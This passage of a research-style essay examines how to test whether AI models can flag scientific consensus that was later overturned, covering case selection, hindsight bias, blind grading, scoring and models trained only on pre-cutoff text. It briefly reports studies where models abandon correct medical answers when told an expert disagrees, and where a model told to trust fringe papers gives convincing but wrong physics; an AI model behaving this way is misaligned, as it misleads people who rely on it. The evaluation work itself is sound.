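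The US guidelines for 2025 to 2030, released in January 2026, keep the 10% limit on saturated fat and call for more research on which fats are healthiest. A tester who relied on press coverage could think the limit had been dropped. Food Tank's *New Dietary Guidelines Focus on Reducing Processed Foods and Promoting Whole Foods* (2026) quotes the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., saying "We are ending the war on saturated fats". The guidelines also promote red meat and full-fat dairy, and describe butter and beef tallow as healthy cooking fats, according to the consumer group CSPI. In Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines*, experts welcomed the limit but called the advice inconsistent, since people who eat the recommended foods will struggle to stay under it.

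### What a disputed answer does to a score

Suppose a model with a cutoff at the end of 1977 answers, "No trial has shown that this diet prevents deaths from heart disease, so the evidence for the advice is weak." That was a correct reading of the evidence. A tester who uses current British policy as the answer key would count it as a false alarm, because the limit on saturated fat still stands, while one who uses Ramsden and colleagues' analysis would count it as a success. A model that called the benefit proven would score well against the British key despite misreading the evidence.

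Splitting the advice into separate claims removes some of the difficulty:

| Claim | Evidence at the end of 1977 | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated fat raises blood cholesterol | Strong, from feeding experiments | Accepted |
| Replacing saturated fat with vegetable oil prevents deaths from heart disease | Small trials with no clear effect | Disputed |
| Everyone should keep total fat to about 30% of calories | No trial of that limit | Dropped in the US, kept by the World Health Organization |
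| Everyone should limit cholesterol in food to 300 milligrams a day | Official bodies disagreed | Dropped in the US |

The claim about cholesterol in food is the best candidate for a scored question. For the claim about vegetable oil, a tester can fairly score whether the model correctly described the evidence available in 1977, but not whether it predicted the truth.

A separate limit is that no model with a 1977 cutoff could have learned the Minnesota results, however well it reasoned, because they were unpublished, on tapes and in files. At best it might have identified, from the conference reports, a very large trial that had ended in 1973 without a full publication, and flagged the missing results. Such gaps also tend to favour the consensus. If researchers are slower to publish results that contradict an accepted belief, a model trained on published results will overestimate the support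 for that belief.

Hormone therapy is a much cleaner test. In the 1990s many doctors prescribed hormones to women after menopause, partly to protect their hearts, because women who took hormones had much less heart disease in cohort studies. But these women also tended to be richer and healthier to begin with. In 1998 a trial in 2,763 women who already had heart disease found no overall benefit. Then in 2002 the Women's Health Initiative reported on a trial that had randomly assigned 16,608 mostly healthy women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The trial had stopped early, after about five years, and the women on hormones had 29% more heart disease than those on the placebo.

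A model with a 2001 cutoff could have flagged the belief that hormones protect against heart disease, using the 1998 trial and the differences between women who took hormones and those who didn't. The tester could check that flag against a large trial of the same treatment and outcome. Even here the answer key has to be narrow, because researchers still argue about women who start hormones soon after menopause. It can safely say "This combination does not protect postmenopausal women in general from heart disease", but "hormones are bad for the heart" is too broad.

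## How should such a test be designed and scored?

Hormone therapy is a usable case, but one answer is weak evidence of a model's judgment. In a proper test, the tester asks the model the same question about many accepted views, some of which were later overturned and some of which held up, and compares how often it flags each kind. The tester has to choose the cases by a rule, set a cutoff, assemble the evidence, word the question neutrally, record a probability, freeze the answer and give it to graders who do not know the outcome. The tester's knowledge of the outcome can influence any of these steps. This hindsight contamination can occur even if the model's training data contain nothing from after the cutoff.

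### Choosing cases by a rule

People remember famous scientific errors partly because the warning signs look so plain in the retelling, so a test built from them will contain too many that were easy to see. Present-day models also know famous cases best. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) compared 12 models on medical reversals and found them nearly perfect on long-settled ones but substantially worse on those from around the time of their training or later.

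The remedy is to fix a rule before looking up any outcomes. For example, the tester could take every recommendation that a country's heart specialists issued in 1990, write down what will count as a reversal, and only then check which had been reversed by 2015. This brings in dull cases along with famous ones. Few of the recommendations will have been reversed, so the tester can save work by keeping all the reversals and only a random sample of the recommendations that held up. The tester then chooses the share of reversals in the test, and that share affects how to read the scores.

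The fact that a question is being asked can also give a model a clue to the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) compares this to a visit from a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because otherwise the visitor could not yet know it. The paper also examines forecasting questions that other researchers wrote after the events, and finds that even weak text classifiers could answer more than 80% of one set correctly by using shortcuts in the questions. Similarly, a question about an obscure belief from 1978 suggests that the belief was later overturned. This clue is much weaker if many of the test's questions concern views that held up.

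### Views that survived a challenge

Control cases, in which the accepted view held up, are included to detect a model that always sides with the challenger. The most useful ones had a challenger who, at the time, looked much as Barry Marshall did in 1984.

For example, in 1987 Peter Duesberg, a respected virologist at Berkeley, argued that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. He pointed out that the virus seemed to infect too few immune cells to destroy the immune system, and at the time nobody could fully explain how it did so. But people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions were developing AIDS, and from 1996 drugs that target the virus cut deaths sharply. Around 2000 South Africa's president took the dissenters seriously and the government delayed treatment. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

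Cold fusion collapsed much faster. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, which accepted physics ruled out. Within weeks a few laboratories reported confirming it. Many others could not, and in November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a new source of energy. A reader could reasonably have been unsure in April, but that was much harder to justify by December, so the cutoff matters as much for control cases as for reversals.

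The hardest control cases are those in which the challenger made reasonable objections. In 1957 Britain's Medical Research Council concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who had pioneered the randomised experiment, replied that the evidence was only a correlation, and that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer. He also noticed that in one major study the lung cancer patients had reported inhaling slightly less often than other patients. No one had run a randomised trial, so a model that rejected every causal claim not tested in one would have sided with Fisher. With the same rule, it would have caught the error about heart-rhythm drugs. To get both cases right, a model has to judge how strong the evidence is when there is no randomised trial.

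A model can also make a wrong challenge sound convincing. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, set up two versions of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, the altered version never got more than 2, while ordinary ChatGPT got between 6 and 10. The altered version's answers described the signals picked up by LIGO, the main detector, as real but not as ripples in spacetime. The non-physicists on the team could not have told the good answers from the bad without help.

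Collins and colleagues told the models which papers to believe, so this demonstrated obedience more than it tested judgment. It does show that a tester cannot grade a flag by how well the model argues for it, and how far the choice of documents can determine the answer.

### Setting the cutoff and assembling the evidence

The cutoff should fall before the decisive evidence appeared, which may be years before the official change of position. With a cutoff at the end of 1993, a model could just read the ulcer trials and agree with them. Using several cutoffs, say 5, 10 and 20 years before the reversal, shows when a model first flags the consensus. A separate problem is whether a model's knowledge really stops at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that the usual check, comparing scores on events before and after the cutoff, cannot settle this.

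The tester then has to assemble a dossier, the set of documents the model will read. Someone who knows the outcome is poorly suited to this task. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed why in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. For some students, the account ended with a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, whether or not it was true. In one group, students told that the British had won put the chance of that outcome at 57%, compared with 34% for those told no outcome. Across all the events and outcomes Fischhoff tested, reporting an outcome raised its estimated chance by an average of about 11 percentage points.

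The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. The account mentioned that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those who thought the Gurkas had won and 4.3 for those who had read no outcome. A tester who knows how the ulcer story ends will similarly think Palmer's stain belongs in the dossier, and may leave out twenty papers on acid that looked just as important in 1960.

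Deleting the giveaway words does not solve this. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) examines tests in which an AI reads a description of a patient and names the diagnosis. Test builders usually write these descriptions from hospital records completed after doctors knew the diagnosis. Given only what hospitals had recorded up to the patients' arrival, four models chose the right diagnosis from 50 categories 25.4% of the time. Their accuracy was 39.7% with the kind of summary such tests use and 45.3% with the histories in the discharge records. Removing the names of diagnoses from every version left the gaps unchanged. Some of the gap arises because the arrival records lack the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside, so these figures set an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

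The tester can build a safer dossier mechanically, by searching a database for the terms of the consensus itself, keeping everything published before the cutoff, and drawing a random sample if there is too much. The model reads the original texts, with no summary by the tester. Ordinary search engines are unsuitable even with a date limit, because they rank old pages by what people have cared about since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. A plain keyword search avoids most of this bias.

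If a summary is unavoidable, someone who doesn't know which cases are reversals should write it. The tester can also check it for signs of hindsight. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias in news stories, lists some, including phrases like "it was always clear that" and the habit of citing early warnings while ignoring how uncertain people were at the time.

### Wording the question

"Critics have questioned whether hormones protect the heart. Are they right?" is a bad question because it tells the model which claim to doubt and suggests that it may be wrong. Such hints measurably affect answers. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) had models answer questions in medicine, science and law, told them that an expert disagreed, and let them answer again. In medicine, the accuracy of five models fell from 87% to 79%. On the questions with the clearest answers, 904 of the 1,267 changes turned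 a right answer into a wrong one. Four other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, were steadier, with accuracy in medicine falling from 90% to 87%.

The remedy is to use the same template for every case, reversals and controls alike. The ulcer question suggested earlier would work, with only its first sentence changed for each topic. Follow-up questions could copy the design of *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which tested medical answers that several AI assistants, rather than experts, had agreed on. Each model received evidence against the agreed answer and an instruction not to change it "unless the evidence genuinely warrants it". Models then abandoned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. The instruction alone had no effect, so the evidence must have made the difference.

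### Recording and freezing the answer

A probability is more useful than a yes or no because it distinguishes a 30% chance that a consensus is wrong from a 2% chance. The tester also needs to decide in advance what counts as flagging a consensus as doubtful, for instance any probability above 15%, or a rating of "weak" for the evidence. A lower probability threshold catches more reversals but raises more false alarms. The tester then stores each answer with a date and never edits it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Hui Mao, 2026) applies this rule to research questions in astronomy.

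Freezing the answers doesn't help if the tester has already tried forty prompts and kept the best. In finance, this is a familiar way to produce worthless backtests. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, measure the effect using the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average return above that of a safe asset by how much the return varies. If someone tests ten strategies on a year of prices, and each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best will still show a ratio of 1.57 on average, which looks excellent. For N such strategies, the expected best ratio is less than √(2 ln N), a limit that rises with N. With five years of data, they calculate, anyone who tries more than 45 independent versions is almost sure to find one with an impressive ratio of 1 but no real merit.

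The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Imagine a test of 20 cases, half of them reversals, and ten prompts that each produce random guesses. Each prompt has about a 6% chance of getting 14 or more cases right. If their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 45%.

Prompts can change real research findings too. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 tasks in which social scientists use language models to label texts. By choosing among 18 models and a handful of paraphrased prompts, a researcher could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the false hypotheses. Even with the best models in the study, researchers who chose honestly would have drawn wrong conclusions roughly 31% of the time. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch, 2025) compares deliberately choosing prompts to get a desired result with p-hacking,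 the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

Testers can guard against this by splitting the cases in advance, developing the prompt on one part, registering it publicly, and running it once on the other. They can also report every prompt and model they tried. The second part protects the result only if testers use it once, because if they keep returning to it, they are tuning on it too.

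### Grading without the outcome

Fischhoff's later experiments suggest that knowing the outcome may bias graders. He told a new group of students the outcomes but asked them to answer as if they did not know. They still rated the reported outcomes about 9 points more likely than uninformed students did. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had answered, the gap was again about 9 points. A grader who knows that bacteria cause ulcers may therefore see a vague remark about infection as foresight, and may believe that any competent reader would have made it.

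The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work. One, with 890 people, clearly succeeded and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. One of these, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. People may also be able to correct for what they know. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome lowered its average probability from 59% to 49% when the researchers asked them to judge as if they didn't know it. Blind grading takes little enough effort to be worth doing whichever of these results is typical.

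Scoring works best in two parts. A computer can score the probabilities, using an answer key that someone wrote before seeing any of the model's answers. People need to judge only the reasoning. They see the model's answer and the dossier, but not the outcome, and check whether the model described the evidence correctly. Most doctors already know how the ulcer case turned out, so the graders should come from other fields and most of the cases should be obscure. At least two people should grade each answer, because agreement can be poor even among careful graders. In Mao's astronomy study, two blinded people agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

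### Turning answers into scores

Suppose a test covers 1,000 consensus claims. Experts later reverse 20 of them, and the other 980 hold up. A model flags 12 of the 20 and 49 of the 980. Three numbers describe its performance:

- Sensitivity is the share of reversals that the model flagged, here 12/20, or 60%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of claims that held up but that the model flagged anyway, here 49/980, or 5%.
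- The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 60/5, or 12. The model is 12 times as likely to flag a claim that will fall as one that will hold up.

Only 12 of the model's 61 flags were right, or about 20%, even though the model looks very good. Before a flag, the odds that a claim will be reversed are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of 12, giving 12 to 49. The share of correct flags is low because there are so many sound claims that even a 5% error rate on them produces more false flags than there are reversals.

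The share of correct flags therefore depends heavily on the base rate. This table keeps the sensitivity at 60% and the false alarm rate at 5%:

| Base rate of reversals | Correct flags per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 50% | 300 | 25 | 92% |

If a test used equal numbers of reversals and controls, 92% of the model's flags would be right. In a field where 2% of claims are overturned, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. A test report should therefore give the sensitivity and the false alarm rate separately, and use them to calculate the share of correct flags for several plausible base rates. These calculations assume that both rates are the same in the new field as in the test. A flag that is right 20% of the time can still be useful, because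 a flagged claim is ten times as likely to be wrong as the average claim in that field. That may justify rereading the evidence or running a trial, but hardly stopping a treatment.

The Brier score measures how accurate the model's probabilities are. It is the average of (p − y)² over all claims, where p is the probability the model gave to a claim being wrong, and y is 1 if experts reversed the claim and 0 if it held up. Lower is better. If the model in the example gives each flagged claim a 20% chance of being wrong and every other claim 1%, it scores 0.0176. That is slightly better than the 0.0196 it would get by giving all 1,000 claims the base rate of 2%. If it had given the same flagged claims a 90% chance, its overconfidence would have raised the score to 0.048, more than twice as bad as the constant guess.

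Brier scores are not comparable across questions with different base rates. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses but knows nothing about the rare events scores about 0.1, which looks better because lower scores are better. Reversals are rare events, so a tester should compare the model with a constant guess within each kind of claim rather than average over all claims.

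Lead time is the gap between the reversal and the earliest cutoff at which the model raises a flag that it repeats at every later cutoff. If a model flags heart-rhythm drugs at a 1983 cutoff and every later one, its lead time on the 1989 trial is six years. The tester has to fix the date of the reversal beforehand, because the choice can decide the result. The seven-year lead that Moore and colleagues reported on ulcers becomes a three-year lag if the tester counts from Warren and Marshall's 1984 study. Lead time is informative only alongside the false alarm rate, since a model that flags everything has the longest lead time possible.

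### What the model has to beat

A score is hard to interpret without a simpler method to compare it with. In medicine the natural baseline is the rule "flag every practice with no randomised trial behind it". It needs only a literature search, and it would have caught the heart-rhythm drugs. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* includes examples that fit the rule, such as a recommendation about obesity in liver transplant patients that was first based on evidence weaker than a controlled trial. But a list of reversals leaves out the sound recommendations that had equally weak support, so it can't be used to count the rule's false alarms. The case of smoking suggests there could be many. If the rule caught 15 of the 20 reversals in the example and also flagged 245 of the 980 sound claims, its likelihood ratio would be 3, and a model with a ratio of 12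 would clearly improve on it.

Another baseline is to flag any view that a qualified scientist has attacked in print. This would flag the views that were later reversed, but it would also wrongly flag the ones Duesberg and Fisher attacked. The tester should also give a simple text classifier the questions without the dossiers. If it can tell reversals from controls, the wording of the questions is revealing the answers.

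Human experts should get the same dossier and question as the model. Specialists in the field will usually know the outcome, so the tester may have to recruit scientists from neighbouring fields and leave out the cases they recognise. If these readers flag the same claims as the model, the model may be no better than a careful outsider with time to read, though much cheaper. If both do far better than the specialists did at the time, the dossier may contain hints about the outcome. The most impressive result would be a model that catches reversals the human readers miss, with no more false alarms.

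## Can a model be trained only on text from before a date?

A neutral dossier and blind graders help little if the model already knows how the dispute ended. The most direct remedy is a vintage model, which is trained only on old text. Several groups have built them in the past two years, and the largest known one has 13 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Builders who checked their training data closely have usually found some text from after the cutoff, and the models are far weaker than the AI systems people consult today. The ones that can answer questions have cutoffs of 1946 or earlier, or 1999 or later, but most of the medical reversals described so far fall in between.

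### From printed page to chatbot

Two English-language models released in 2026 are examples of this approach. Levine and colleagues' talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters. Its training text contains 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), all supposedly published before 1931. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters, a cutoff of 1913 and a training corpus of 54 billion tokens.

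Talkie's corpus contains books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. It stops at the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from books in Harvard's library. The Royal Society papers that Luo and colleagues added make up only 0.13%, so the corpus contains much less of the debate between scientists in journals than a historian of science would want.

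All of this text was on paper, so software had to convert page images into characters, and conventional software often garbles the text. Kocur (2026) describes a similar corpus, of Polish printed from 1800 to 1918, in *Wieszcz-XIX*. Kocur checked twenty short passages from it by hand and found eleven nearly clean. Nobody could have corrected the other nine, because they had errors such as two columns interleaved line by line, or a clause that broke off and continued with a different one. To limit such errors, Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books whose scans scored above 92 on a quality measure.

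Next, the builders remove later material. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases, then dropped those documents. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete library stamps, web addresses, donors' notes and similar additions to the old pages.

Then they build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It gives common strings of letters their own tokens, so a tokenizer built from modern text might store "antibiotic" as a single token, which would be a small hint that the word matters. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building theirs from the historical corpus. Next comes pretraining, which trains the model to predict the next token. Old text is scarce, so TypewriterLM's training made about two and a half passes through its corpus.

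The result is a base model, which can only continue text. It will not reliably answer questions until its builders tune it on examples of instructions and good replies. Ordinary examples are full of modern knowledge, so both teams made their own.

For talkie, Levine and colleagues first drew on old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then trained talkie to produce replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a present-day model, graded highly. Its average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last round of training used conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

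Luo and colleagues applied a stricter rule, which allowed each reply in their tuning data to contain only words from a passage printed before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program removed any reply that broke the rule. They tuned one version of the model on about a thousand examples and another on 287,860. Present-day models still had some influence, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for the smaller set and a language model helped choose which examples to keep.

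In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger version of talkie that summer, at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. They also estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There was still no sign of the larger talkie in early December, and the only version in Alex Liu's list of vintage models, from an October paper, has 13 billion parameters.

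### Cutoffs that suit medical cases

A model trained only on text up to 1930 can't be used to test judgment about ulcers as of 1980. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models from Zurich and Cologne, trained on 80 billion tokens. According to daily.dev, its cutoffs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, the last of which is a little closer to 1980.

Finance researchers have built models with much later cutoffs for their own backtests. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, introduced ChronoGPT, which has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. A follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), added versions that follow instructions. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling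 Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, with a new version for every month of the same period.

Of the medical cases described so far, these model families suit only hormone therapy, which needs a cutoff of 2001. The ulcer, dietary fat and heart-rhythm cases need cutoffs between 1960 and 1988, and no question-answering model exists for those dates. This is largely due to a lack of available text. Most books from those decades are still in copyright, and the web archive that Yan's and Kelly's teams used starts in 2013. Computing power is a smaller obstacle for models of this size. Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours of A100 processor time for each round of pretraining, and Kocur trained three much smaller Polish models for about $104 in total.

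The finance models also provide a rare measurement of how much later knowledge inflates backtest results. Yan and colleagues had their models label 61,290 news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated trading on those labels. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each year's headlines were labelled by the model from the year before. It rose to 3.65 when the 2024 model, whose training text covered what happened to the companies, labelled headlines from every year. Yan and colleagues think better training data is unlikely to explain the difference.

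*SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) presents the closest match for science, a family of models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2025, trained on papers, patents and educational web pages. These models only convert documents into lists of numbers for comparing them, so they cannot produce a judgment about whether a consensus is well supported. Citations can also leak later information into such models, a problem peculiar to science. Builders often train them to treat papers as related when one cites the other, and a citation made in 2020 carries information about which papers from 2010 turned out to matter. Gebhart and Funk therefore removed every citation made after each model's cutoff.

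### How later text gets in

The language model talkie was supposed to be trained only on text written no later than 1930. But an early version with 7 billion parameters correctly answered that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and named several New Deal laws, though it got some of their dates wrong. The released version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

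Wrong dates in library catalogues are one way later text gets into the training data. Kocur found the word "hitler" in 331 documents of the Polish collection before cleaning it. A separate check found 13 scans of modern books that filtering by the catalogue's date field had missed. Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, including a few hundred removed only because they were duplicates.

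Dates inside a text are also an unreliable guide to when it was written. Scanning software misread 1289 as 1989 in an old encyclopedia, and a document from 1908 described a loan running until 1968. A filter that deleted every mention of a later year would also delete some of what people at the time expected to happen, which a backtest needs.

Some old books have no publication date. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, tried to build a Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 by dating each book from the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained little from after 1644 except scattered material from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, it continued with the name of the reign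 that began in 1851.

Long-running publications caused some of TypewriterLM's leaks. Harvard's catalogue sometimes dates every volume of a journal to the year the first one appeared, so later volumes pass the date filter. Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 leaked into the model, probably from a survey of American mineral resources that began in 1882. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into an earlier version. Luo and colleagues found that the likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which the catalogue dated to 1789. This is a serious problem for tests on science and medicine, because most of the evidence appears in journals.

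New introductions and footnotes to old books are harder to find because the text around them is old. After Liu had redated and cleaned the Chinese corpus, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by an editor working in 1924. A test of that model's medical judgment would be unreliable, because the notes may correct the same errors the model is being tested on.

The scanning software can introduce later facts. Newer systems, built on modern language models, make fewer mistakes than older ones, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page. The team is now developing its own text-recognition system for historical print.

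Tuning can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues concede that using a present-day model as judge inevitably makes talkie less true to its period. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists, like a web article. The lists are harmless by themselves, but a modern judge could also reward modern standards of evidence. For example, it might give a model higher grades for requesting randomised trials, which doctors began to use widely only after the Second World War. A model with a 1930 cutoff might then criticise the medicine of its day on grounds that few doctors of the time would have thought of.

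Web text is easier to date. Yan and colleagues sorted pages by the date an archive copied them, and a page copied in 2015 cannot contain anything written in 2016. Some pages were written long before they were copied, but this does no harm.

A leak matters only if it bears on the question. Knowing about Roosevelt should not help a model judge the causes of ulcers, but a single misdated medical textbook could reveal the answer. An overall leak rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular case is safe.

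### Measuring surprise

One way to look for leaks is to measure how much accounts of later events surprise the model. For each token in a text, a language model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The lower those probabilities, the more surprising the text. Luo and colleagues express this as bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / (B × ln 2)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens of the text, and B is the text's length in bytes, which for English is roughly the number of letters and spaces. Dividing by B allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. For a 100-byte sentence, a score 0.1 higher means the model gave the sentence a probability about a thousand times lower.

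The HISTORY-EVENT benchmark contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. The model is given a short description of each event and the year it happened. If the cutoff worked, the model should predict the text less well for events after it, which means a higher score in bits per byte. TypewriterLM's base version averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for those after, while talkie's averaged 1.14 and 1.61. Scores for Llama 3.1, an ordinary model, stayed fairly level across the centuries.

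This is decent evidence that most later text is missing, but not that all of it is, and the rise can have other causes. In a similar test using Chinese court annals, Liu trained two small models that differed mainly in whether their training data also included records from after 1820. The extra records removed about half of the rise in surprise, and the two models' results diverged in the decade where those records began. So the measure does respond to missing sources, but it did not show the intended cutoff year. The model meant to stop in 1840 already showed rising surprise in the 1820s, because the court chronicles in its training data end in 1820.

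More worryingly for a tester, none of Liu's measurements could detect the later material known to be in the corpus, because an average over hundreds of passages barely changes when a few books are misdated.

### Measuring recall

The other approach is to ask the model about later events directly. For each event, Luo and colleagues asked whether the model knew of it, what it was and what year it happened. They used 1,744 events that a present-day model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could describe and date correctly, and had Gemini mark the answers. The strict standard requires the right year and a correct detail not given in the question, while the relaxed standard drops the year requirement.

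The table gives the results for versions that can answer questions. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff shows knowledge, but a correct answer about a later event suggests that text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict / relaxed | Later events recalled, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
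| TypewriterLM (larger tuning set) | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM (smaller tuning set) | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 3.6% / 20.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

These leak rates are low partly because the models recall so little. TimeCapsuleLLM, which has no detectable leaks, has almost no detectable knowledge of any kind. Even talkie, under strict scoring, recalled only about a third of the events it should have learned, so it would probably fail to recall many facts that had leaked into its training data through a few documents.

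The test can miss a lot of leaked knowledge. Talkie has a strict leak rate of 0.0%, but its builders say it has knowledge of the postwar division of Germany, and in an earlier run of the same test it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. The questions also cover only famous events that a modern model has learned about, so a model could show no knowledge of those events and still have been trained on a 1985 paper on stomach bacteria.

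Inspecting the training text is more sensitive than either measure. Liu searched the cleaned Chinese corpus for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not checked for, and found at least four whole books that were probably too late, along with many prefaces and notes. Kocur checked the library records of the literary works in the Polish corpus and found 90 documents, 0.04% of the text, that were certainly too late. Most were modern translations. A tester with access to the corpus could also search it for terms specific to each case. For ulcers with a 1980 cutoff, the tester would search for "Helicobacter", the names of Marshall and Warren, and any mention of bacteria in the stomach.

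### The price in ability

Vintage models are weak partly because the texts they train on were poorly scanned. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional scans of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The remaining loss is hard to recover because the most accurate scanning systems also add modern facts to the text.

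To find out how else the cutoff affects performance, talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on web text. Talkie did worse on average, but about half of the gap disappeared once they removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have understood. They suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. Talkie came close to its twin on basic language and arithmetic, so a model does seem able to learn to read from old text.

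The wording of modern tests may also be unfair to models trained only on old text. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 48% to 41%.

Even so, these models' scores are low. On an easy set of school science questions, talkie got 56% right and TypewriterLM 43%, compared with 51% for GPT-2 XL and 77% for Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. Yan and colleagues tested the 2024 versions of all three families of finance models on MMLU, a harder multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, including medicine, on which guessing scores 25%. All of them scored between 23% and 25%. Ordinary models of similar size scored between 23% and 27%, so the low scores are mainly due to the models' small size.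 Kelly and colleagues found that when models with cutoffs are scaled up, their scores on tests of common sense and language get closer to those of ordinary models.

This makes a failure hard to interpret. If ChronoGPT with a 2001 cutoff did not flag hormone therapy, the most likely explanation would be that it cannot follow an argument about confounding, however strong or weak the evidence was at the time. The amount a model can read at once is also a problem. TypewriterLM can take in 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words or about one long medical paper, so it would have to read the dossier for the ulcer case in pieces. For these reasons, many testers use a present-day model instead, which has its own problems.

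### What later generations chose to keep

Even if a team dated every document correctly, removed every footnote and tuned its model without modern help, the leakage that Evans called unavoidable would remain, because people who knew the outcome decided which old documents to keep, reprint and scan. For example, if librarians after 1882 took better care of papers that treated tuberculosis as an infection than of papers that treated it as hereditary, the infectious theory would be more common, and perhaps better argued, in the model's training data than in what a reader saw in 1880.

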